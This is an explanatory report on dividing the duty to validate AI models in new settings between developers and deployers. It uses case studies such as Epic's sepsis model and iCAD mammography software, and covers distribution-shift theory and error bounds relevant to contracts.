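# Who must show that an AI model works in a new setting: dividing the duty between developer and deployer, and writing proof into contracts

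## What does it mean for a model to be valid in a new setting?

Organisations often use artificial intelligence (AI) models that somebody else built. A hospital buys software that reads scans, a bank licenses a credit score, and an employer subscribes to a service that ranks applicants. The buyer usually cannot inspect or retrain the model, and its patients, borrowers or applicants differ from the people whose data was used to build it. A model that did well in its developer's tests may therefore do worse for the buyer. Laws, supervisors and contracts divide the duty to check this in different ways.

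*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial cancer-detection product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 past examinations from a breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The programme takes its X-rays at six sites, on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. The product carried the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU product rules, and was licensed for all the machines. It scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated scores at or above a single threshold as alarms. They chose the threshold that maximised accuracy across the whole programme. The product then flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It caught 67 of 74 cancers on Siemens images but only 23 of 35 on Philips images.

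Philips images still scored about ten points lower than the others after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, so these differences between the women do not explain the gap. Neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the gap at first. An iCAD executive said the roughly 6 million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed description of them. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images, though they cannot rule out other causes, such as how each machine processes images. The study simulated the software deciding alone, whereas iCAD intends it to work alongside a radiologist, and 35 cancers is a small number. Still, a buyer could not have learned of the problem from the licence or the CE mark.

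### The parties, the setting and the word "valid"

The *developer* is the organisation that trains and supplies a model, here iCAD. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in its own work, such as a screening programme. The nearest term to "developer" in the EU's AI Act is "provider", as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, while contracts tend to use "vendor" or "supplier". A *setting* is the people, input data, equipment, workflow and period in which a model is used. By that definition, the St. Gallen programme contained at least three settings, one for each make of machine, although it is a single customer with a single licence.

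A model can be valid only for a particular setting. NIST, the US standards agency, follows the international standard ISO 9000 in defining validation as objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that it is wrong to call a medical prediction model "valid" or "validated" in general, and that it can only be called "valid for" the populations and settings in which it has been assessed.

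Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates whether an emergency patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its makers developed it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city, which is good evidence for using it in Manchester. A London hospital that wants to use it needs a new test, even though the model is unchanged. A further study in Australia and New Zealand provides little evidence about how well it would work in London. They call the difference between the people a model was tested on and the people it will be used for a "validation gap". Some gap in time is unavoidable, because use always comes after testing.

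A deployer can also lose validity without moving the model to a new setting, by treating its output as a measure of something else. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer with a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence and rejects the application. But retention also depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so an accurate forecast of it does not measure diligence. Mukundan and colleagues call this a failure of construct validity, meaning that the output does not measure what its user thinks it measures. They distinguish it from external validity, which concerns whether evidence from one setting extends to another. Most of the dispute between developers and deployers is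 about external validity, but a developer has a fair complaint if the deployer uses the output to measure something else without saying so.

### How settings differ

*Distribution shift* is statisticians' term for a difference between the setting where a model was developed and the setting where it is used. Here X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. *dashi* (2026), a paper on software for detecting such shifts in health data, distinguishes three kinds by what changes and what stays fixed.

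- **Different cases arrive (covariate shift).** The mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the chance of the outcome for any given input, P(Y|X), does not. A hospital in a retirement town sees older patients than the hospital that supplied the training data, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms runs the same risk in both.
- **The outcome becomes more or less common (prior shift).** P(Y) changes, while people with the condition look as they did before, and so do people without it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) has the example of a model whose developer trained it when a disease was rare and whose users then rely on it during an outbreak.
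- **The same inputs now mean something else (concept shift).** P(Y|X) itself changes. New clinical guidelines may lead doctors to give a different label to a patient with exactly the same features, or a new treatment may alter the course of a disease.

Real changes often mix these. When hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic, both the frequency of codes and the relationships between them changed, and older prediction models performed worse, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*.

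The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the type of data. In images, the usual problem is a change in the inputs, because people label the same picture in much the same way everywhere. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) reports that concept shift is common in tables of records, because variables that matter are missing from the table. For example, a lender's applicants in two towns may have identical incomes and credit histories, but the application form doesn't record that the main employer in one town is about to close. A deployer can detect a change in inputs as soon as cases come in, but it can confirm a change in what those inputs mean only once it knows how the cases turned out.

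Prior shift is easy to underrate because a model can become much less useful while its headline figures all remain true. Suppose a test catches 80% of true cases (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of everyone else (its *specificity*), and a specialist clinic gives it to 1,000 people, 20% of whom have the condition. The test catches 160 of the 200 people who have the condition and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who do not, so 160 of its 240 alarms, or 67%, are right.

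In a general population where 2% have the condition, the same test catches 16 of the 20 true cases among 1,000 people and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are right. The model has not changed, and an alarm still multiplies the odds of having the condition by 0.80/0.10 = 8, but those odds start at 1 to 49 instead of the clinic's 1 to 4. Staff therefore follow up about six false alarms for every real case, compared with one for every two real cases at the clinic.

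*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that the rarer a disease is, the weaker a positive result is as evidence of disease and the stronger a negative result is as evidence of its absence. This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but the same text warns that both can vary with prevalence in practice. One reason is that places with a lot of disease tend to see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. Although the arithmetic is standard, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, says that common development workflows do not sufficiently address the problem of prevalence shift. A deployer that knows its own prevalence can at least do this calculation before buying, without examining the model's internals.

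### Ranking and calibration

A model can fail in a new setting in two ways, through poor discrimination or poor calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks people, giving higher scores to those who have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the AUC, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome.

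EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, kept ranking patients well by risk while its estimates of that risk grew less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the figures were 7.6% and 2.8%. Patients had grown older, which raised the predictions, while care had apparently improved, which reduced deaths. The c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Surgeons could therefore still use the score to judge which of two patients was at greater risk, but not to tell a patient the chance of dying.

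Calibration is generally the more fragile of the two, as Van Calster and colleagues stress. They cite a test of a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths, using patient groups from 16 countries. In a new group, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

The distinction matters to a buyer because the remedies differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography model at 12 London screening sites, where its output did not influence any woman's care. The model separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had on older images, with an AUC of 0.98 both times. But the team had set the alarm threshold on data from about 2016, and by late 2023 it was too sensitive. The model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening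 service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

A deployer that cannot retrain a model may still be able to change its threshold, if the developer allows it, but a new threshold does not fix poor ranking. In St. Gallen, a separate threshold for the Philips machines raised the number of cancers caught from 23 to 27 of 35, but Blum and colleagues still judged performance on those machines poor. They concluded that some programmes may have to stop using the product on certain machines.

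### Internal, external and local validation

Developers normally report some form of validation, but its value to a deployer depends on whose data it used. In *internal validation*, the test data come from the same source as the training data, as when the developer sets aside a random part of one dataset. This guards against overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training sample, but it cannot expose a quirk that runs through the whole source. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers compared fracture patients with others who matched them in age, sex, weight and similar traits, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's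 apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled its patients, which differs from one hospital to another.

*External validation* tests a model on data from another place or a later period, but official bodies define the term differently. Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, used the term for tests on data from a different source, even if the developer ran them. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, reserves it for tests by an independent party. A buyer who reads that a model is "externally validated" should ask which meaning the seller intends and where the data came from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that tests on whatever data happen to be available are of limited value and often mislead.

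*Local validation* tests the finished model on data from the setting where the deployer will use it. It gives the deployer the most direct evidence of whether the model works there, but it is not always necessary. Sperrin and colleagues hold that careful internal validation can be enough when the development data are plentiful and already represent the target setting. External studies, however many there are, cannot establish that a model will work at the next site. Collins and colleagues write that nobody can ever prove a model "always valid", which limits what a developer can promise in advance.

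### Who holds what

The developer holds the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the training data and the results of its own tests. It knows which machines, regions and years the data cover, and which versions of the model failed during development. The deployer often sees little of this. Helsedirektoratet notes that a model's internal logic is frequently out of reach for commercial reasons. In the EU, the formal channel between the two is the "instructions for use", which *Article 3* of the AI Act defines as information from the provider, particularly about a system's intended purpose and proper use. An accurate statement of purpose can still omit how many Philips images were used in training.

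The deployer has the local cases and their outcomes. It also knows how common the condition is, which scanners it has recently replaced, and how its staff work, including what they do when an alarm sounds. But even the deployer gets some of this information late. Kelly and colleagues had to rely on recall rates because they could not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer, and the St. Gallen researchers needed a link to the regional cancer registry to find the cancers that screening had missed.

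Most of the useful checks need something from both the developer and the deployer. Sperrin and colleagues explain that one way to bridge a validation gap is to reweight old test results. An analyst estimates how likely each person in the old test data would be to appear in the new setting, gives more weight to those who resemble the new population, and recalculates the model's performance. The developer usually holds the old test data, while the deployer has access to the new population. The method corrects only for differences that both have recorded, so it will miss a concept shift.

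This makes the duty hard to assign. A developer that had to prove its model valid for every customer would be vouching for scanners, patients and working habits that it has never seen and that the customer can change after signing. A deployer that had to prove validity alone could discover that the model fails on its Philips machines, but could not find out why or repair the model. Helsedirektoratet assigns clinical validation to the health organisation and adds that the supplier often needs to take part. NIST calls it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether a technology suits its purpose. This is sensible, but it does not settle who runs which test, who pays for it, or who answers for the 12 cancers that went unflagged.

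## What has happened when models were moved to settings they were not tested in?

Most models lose some accuracy when they are moved out of the setting where they were built, and a sizeable minority lose a lot. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), the best-known count, covers 86 radiology algorithms that had been tested on data from both the original source and elsewhere. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of them (81%) and stayed the same or improved for the other 16. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fall was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%), including 21 (24%) for which it was at least 0.10.

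Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed older and mostly simpler models that predict heart and vascular disease, and there too 81% of outside tests gave a lower c-statistic than the developers had reported. They measured the loss as a percentage of the original c-statistic's margin above 0.5, the score of a coin toss. The median loss was 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17.2% when they resembled them only distantly. With these losses, a model with a c-statistic of 0.80 would drop to about 0.79 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

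These reviews cover only models that somebody tested, and most were research models that had never been sold. Nobody knows how untested models would perform. *The Challenge Dataset*, by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 5% of papers on prediction models mention an external test in the title or abstract.

### A shortcut that worked only at home

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed that a model can score well in its developer's tests for reasons that do not apply at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, their neural networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside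 hospital than on unseen X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

In the training data, about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

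To test whether the networks predicted pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana, so part of the high score came from recognising the hospital.

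The researchers found this themselves, and no hospital was using the model. Buyers often find it reassuring that a model was trained at several hospitals, but in this case combining the hospitals' data created the shortcut.

### Epic's first sepsis model

The most thoroughly studied case of a bought model is Epic Systems' tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals. It built the tool on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and released it in 2018. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic's information sheet for customers listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

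*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert might have helped.

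Much of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's came from a disagreement about what to measure, rather than from the move to a new setting. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and ignored scores that came too late. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition he considered less clinically meaningful. A study at another hospital, by Cull and colleagues (2023), identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

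Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on timing alone. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and changed only which scores counted:

- With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss.

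The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. This would also have been true at the three health systems where Epic built it. A customer could have spotted the problem without a test by asking how Epic defined onset.

According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic complained that the researchers in the 2021 study had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published studies. The complaint about the definition of sepsis is fair, as Singh accepted. The complaint about calibration is weaker if calibration means only adjusting the scores or the threshold, because that would not change the AUC.

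The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The same model, scored the same way, had AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, so no single figure on an information sheet could have been right for all nine hospitals. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two lowest-scoring hospitals, compared with 4% at one of the two highest-scoring.

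A tool with a poor AUC may still be useful. A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, found that Epic's early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, as Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The trial took place in an emergency department where the alerts also went to pharmacists, so it tested that workflow as well as the model.

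Academics at a customer hospital exposed the problem about three years after Epic released the model. They needed only the scores and the patients' records, which every customer had. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, so hospitals could have learned most of this within their first year of using the model, or before using it if they had scored patients without showing staff the alerts. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, and MedCity News (2021) observed that it was up to hospitals to check that such tools worked for their patients.

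### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and was moving to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Some researchers, including Youssef, Pencina and colleagues in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, take this as a reason to replace one-off external tests with repeated local ones.

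The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had switched to the new version, while the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background. The new version's AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of the new version, so this time the developer's figure was a reasonable guide.

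The AUC measured only how well the model ranked patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before that point. The researchers excluded these patients, so the AUC covers only those the model had a chance to help.

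All four systems had also tuned the model on their own patients first, and Wong and colleagues note that they cannot tell how it would perform without this. The same is true of the largest test of the new version before clinical use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic specified the type of model, its inputs and its settings, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. Each hospital therefore made its own model from a shared specification.

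Mass General Brigham tested Epic's sepsis model before any clinician saw an alert. The model performed as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with Epic's 0.84 to 0.88, although the AUC for the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used. But at a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model flagged about a fifth of all encounters, and only 11% of those flags were correct.

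Other customers have been slower to switch. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Epic's other tools

Sepsis is hard to define and predict, so Epic's sepsis model may not be representative of its other tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of the company's tools, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. The AUCs compare with Epic's own figures as follows.

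| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests, combined | Range of single results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (7 studies) | 0.63–0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (1 study) | – |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (5 studies) | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (3 studies) | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 (3 studies) | 0.71–0.82 |
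| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (2 studies) | 0.58–0.65 |

On average, the first two tools lost almost no performance in new settings, and the readmission tool lost little, but results varied considerably between hospitals. In a single study of surgical patients at seven hospitals, the deterioration tool's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the worst results came from hospitals that tried a general tool on a special group of patients. The readmission tool's result of 0.51 was for people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, and it would be harsh to blame the developer for that.

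The tool for predicting missed appointments did worst, scoring 0.58 in a 2025 test on 92,457 outpatients at JPS Health Network. Predicting missed appointments is an administrative task that involves little medicine, and attendance probably depends on factors such as bus routes and reminder calls, which differ from town to town. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish bad results, in which case the true averages are lower than these.

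### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and IBM advertised the fact. Hospitals in Asia and Europe then compared its advice with their own doctors' choices, with very mixed results:

- In Bengaluru, India, Watson agreed with the hospital's cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, once the specialists had looked again at the cases where they first differed (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018).
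- In Incheon, South Korea, it agreed with the treatment that patients had actually received in 49% of 656 colon cancer cases (Lee and colleagues, 2018).
- In a Chinese study of 362 patients, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer (Zhou and colleagues, 2019).

Agreement with local doctors is a poor substitute for accuracy, since the doctors may be wrong. But much of the disagreement came from legitimate differences between countries in which drugs are licensed, which ones insurers pay for and how surgeons treat a given tumour. The best available treatment for the same patient can therefore differ from one country to another. This is pure concept shift, so more cases from New York would not have fixed it.

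The journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in September 2017 that hospitals outside the United States were complaining that IBM's Watson was biased towards American patients and methods. They also found that a Danish hospital had dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with its advice in only about a third of cases. IBM had told buyers where Watson's training came from, and any hospital could have compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' judgment using the files of patients it had already treated.

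### A child-protection score in Illinois

Illinois's child-welfare department paid for Rapid Safety Feedback, a system that the non-profit Eckerd Connects had first developed for child-protection work in Florida. It scored reports of abuse or neglect by the child's risk of serious harm. In December 2017 David Jackson and Gary Marx of the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the department was abandoning the system, which its director said "didn't seem to be predicting much". The system had given more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or injury, and 369 of them 100%. Several children died whom it had not marked as high risk.

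If the scores had been well calibrated, at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would have been killed or injured. A child-welfare department knows roughly how many children in its care suffer serious harm each year, so it could have seen at once that the figures were absurd, even without access to the algorithm, which Eckerd treated as proprietary. The deployer did find the failure itself, but only after caseworkers had spent months responding to the alerts. It is unclear how much of the problem came from the move from Florida and how much was there from the start, because nobody published a comparison of the two states.

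### Buyers who tested first

A buyer can discover a problem with a small test. Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Mississauga, Canada, was considering a third party's software for sorting chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones first. The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. Sanayei and colleagues ran the software on the hospitals' 250 most recent suitable X-rays and found a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 82.9%.

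They then added 160 images chosen to be difficult or important. The software caught about half of those with critical findings, and it missed an obvious case of air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. Some of the shortfall may again come from differing definitions, because the software looks for ten kinds of abnormality, while the hospitals seem to have counted any abnormality at all. That difference matters little to a radiologist who takes "normal" to mean that an image shows no abnormality. The whole test used 410 images, about 1% of what Trillium handles in a year, and took place in 2022, before the software was used in any patient's care.

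Hospitals have also begun to test language models on site, but they usually measure something other than accuracy. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health in Los Angeles to one of two commercial products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, or to neither. Over two months, doctors with Nabla's product cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5% relative to doctors with neither, while those with Microsoft's showed no significant change. Doctors reported that both products occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. UCLA learned from the trial which product saved its doctors time, but to count the errors, someone would have had to check the notes against what was said in the room.

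## Can a developer prove in advance that a model will work in a new setting?

A developer cannot prove that a model will work in a new setting unless it has labelled cases from that setting or assumes something about how the new setting differs from the old one. A labelled case is one with a known correct answer, such as a mammogram from a woman who was later diagnosed with cancer. This limit is mathematical, so more training data from the old setting will not remove it. Some assumptions are reasonable, though, and a developer that states them can still make a useful promise.

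### What a test score guarantees

A test on held-out cases is strong evidence about further cases from the same source. Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 test cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to any model, however it works inside. It implies that in a test of this size, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by 2 percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 1,500 (2 × exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²)).

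The calculation assumes that the test cases and the later cases are independent random draws from one population. A developer can arrange this within its own data, but the patients of a new hospital are a different population. Testing on more cases from the old source would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs on that source.

It is often unclear which population a language model's test questions represent. Mukundan and colleagues point out that what users type next depends on the model's replies, the interface and the task, so past conversations do not determine future ones. They conclude that an average benchmark score does not guarantee performance in a given use unless someone can justify the link between the two. That may be possible for a narrow, fixed workflow.

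### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do after a move. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½d + λ

The quantity *d* measures how far the inputs differ between the two settings. Any two models of the same type disagree with each other at some rate in each setting. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs of models, is ½*d*. Measuring *d* doesn't require correct answers, because it depends only on the inputs.

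*λ* (lambda) is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single model of that type can achieve. If λ is small, at least one model of that type works well in both settings.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint model h*.

1. In the new setting, the developer's model can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. Its error is therefore at most h*'s error there plus their rate of disagreement there.
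2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than in the old setting.
3. In the old setting, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two error rates combined.

Adding these up gives the old error, ½d and h*'s errors in both settings, which together make λ.

A developer can measure the old error and can estimate d from unlabelled inputs supplied by the deployer. It cannot work out λ, because λ depends on the correct answers in the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of those answers to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old model.

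They tested the theory on models that learned to judge whether Amazon reviews of products such as books or kitchenware were favourable, and then judged reviews of clothing. They treated λ as negligible, which is sensible here because words of praise mean much the same for any product. It would have been a bad assumption for Watson for Oncology, because the right treatment for the same patient differed between countries.

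Even with λ set to zero, the bound was too loose to use as a forecast. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing alone was well above 0.5, so the bound allowed a model to do worse than a coin toss. The estimate was also a lower bound on d. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which is impractical to compute for the models used. Still, models trained on more distant products did make more errors. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for setting a figure in a contract.

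### Ten per cent of the answers reversed

A small example shows why λ matters. A model answers yes or no and is wrong on 5% of cases. In the new setting the inputs look exactly the same, but the correct answer is the opposite in 10% of cases. Something like this could happen if two hospitals defined sepsis differently.

The model used to get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, but the correct answer has since changed for 100 of the 1,000. Each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the new error rate depends on which cases changed.

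| Where the 100 changes fall | Old errors now right | Right answers now wrong | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on cases the model got right | 0 | 100 | 15% |
| At random | 5 | 95 | 14% |
| On all 50 old errors and 50 other cases | 50 | 50 | 5% |

The error may be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and unlabelled data cannot narrow that range. Because the inputs are the same as before, the model's outputs and confidence scores are also the same, so any check based on them will show nothing unusual.

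The bound gives the right worst case here. The inputs have not changed, so d is zero. No model can be right in both settings about the cases where the correct answer differs, so λ is at least 10%. If some model of the same type got every old case right, λ is exactly 10% and the bound is 5% + 0 + 10% = 15%. But this calculation depends on knowing that 10% of the correct answers changed, which a real developer would not know. Without that figure, the error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

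Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on predicting accuracy in a new setting in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows everything about the old setting and has unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one. If the model could be of any kind, the developer can work out its accuracy in the new setting only if the developer's assumptions leave exactly one possible relationship between inputs and answers there. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model for that setting.

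This result concerns what is possible and does not mean that most models do badly in new settings. In the review of radiology algorithms described earlier, about a fifth did as well or better on outside data, but developers could not have identified them in advance from their own data.

### What assumptions buy

The simplest useful assumption is that only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients. If 20% of the developer's test patients were in the older group, the overall error was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. A hospital where 70% of patients are in that group should expect 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. This is the reweighting method from the first section, which reuses old test results, and the hospital needs no labels to do it. It works if patients of a given age are equally hard to judge in both places and if the developer tested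 enough patients of every age the hospital sees, since reweighting can't make up for a group missing from the test.

The same data can give very different answers under different assumptions. The test from the first section catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of everyone else. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, it raises an alarm for 24% of all patients, and 67% of those patients have the condition. Suppose that in a new setting it raises an alarm for only 11.4% of people.

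- If the condition is rarer but otherwise looks the same (prior shift), then 2% of people have it and 14% of alarms are right.
- If only the case mix has changed and an alarm means what it did before (covariate shift), then about 12% of people have the condition and 67% of alarms are still right.

The alarm rate fits both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues proved that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right under both. A deployer that knows roughly how common the condition is could immediately tell which explanation is right, but that knowledge comes from outside the model's data.

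*Causal transportability*, a framework from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, handles more complicated assumptions. An analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each part that may differ between settings. The analyst then uses mathematical rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the result for the new setting. For example, suppose a mammogram depends only on whether the woman has cancer and on the make of the machine. A developer could combine its model's error rates on Philips images from one country with the cancer rate and mix of machines in another. If the way staff position the breast also affects the image and differs between countries, that calculation would be wrong.

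Often the diagram and the data do not settle the answer but do limit it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, developed a general way to calculate the worst error that is consistent with both. They illustrate it with three simple models and simulated data from two known settings:

- The first model relied partly on an unstable clue. It was wrong on 1% and 4% of cases in the known settings and 49% in a new one, and its worst case was 90%.
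- The second used only the causes of the outcome and was wrong on 20% of cases everywhere.
- The third used a consequence of the outcome that arises in the same way everywhere. It was wrong on 3% and 5% of cases in the known settings and 4% in the new one, with a worst case of about 5%.

A buyer who compared only the test scores from the known settings would have picked the first model.

They found the same problem with images of handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was five or more, and the researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the answer in 90% of images in one setting and 80% in another. An ordinarily trained network could be wrong on about 95% of images in a setting where colour behaved differently, while one trained on grey images was wrong on 25% at worst. Colour had the same role as hospital identity in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

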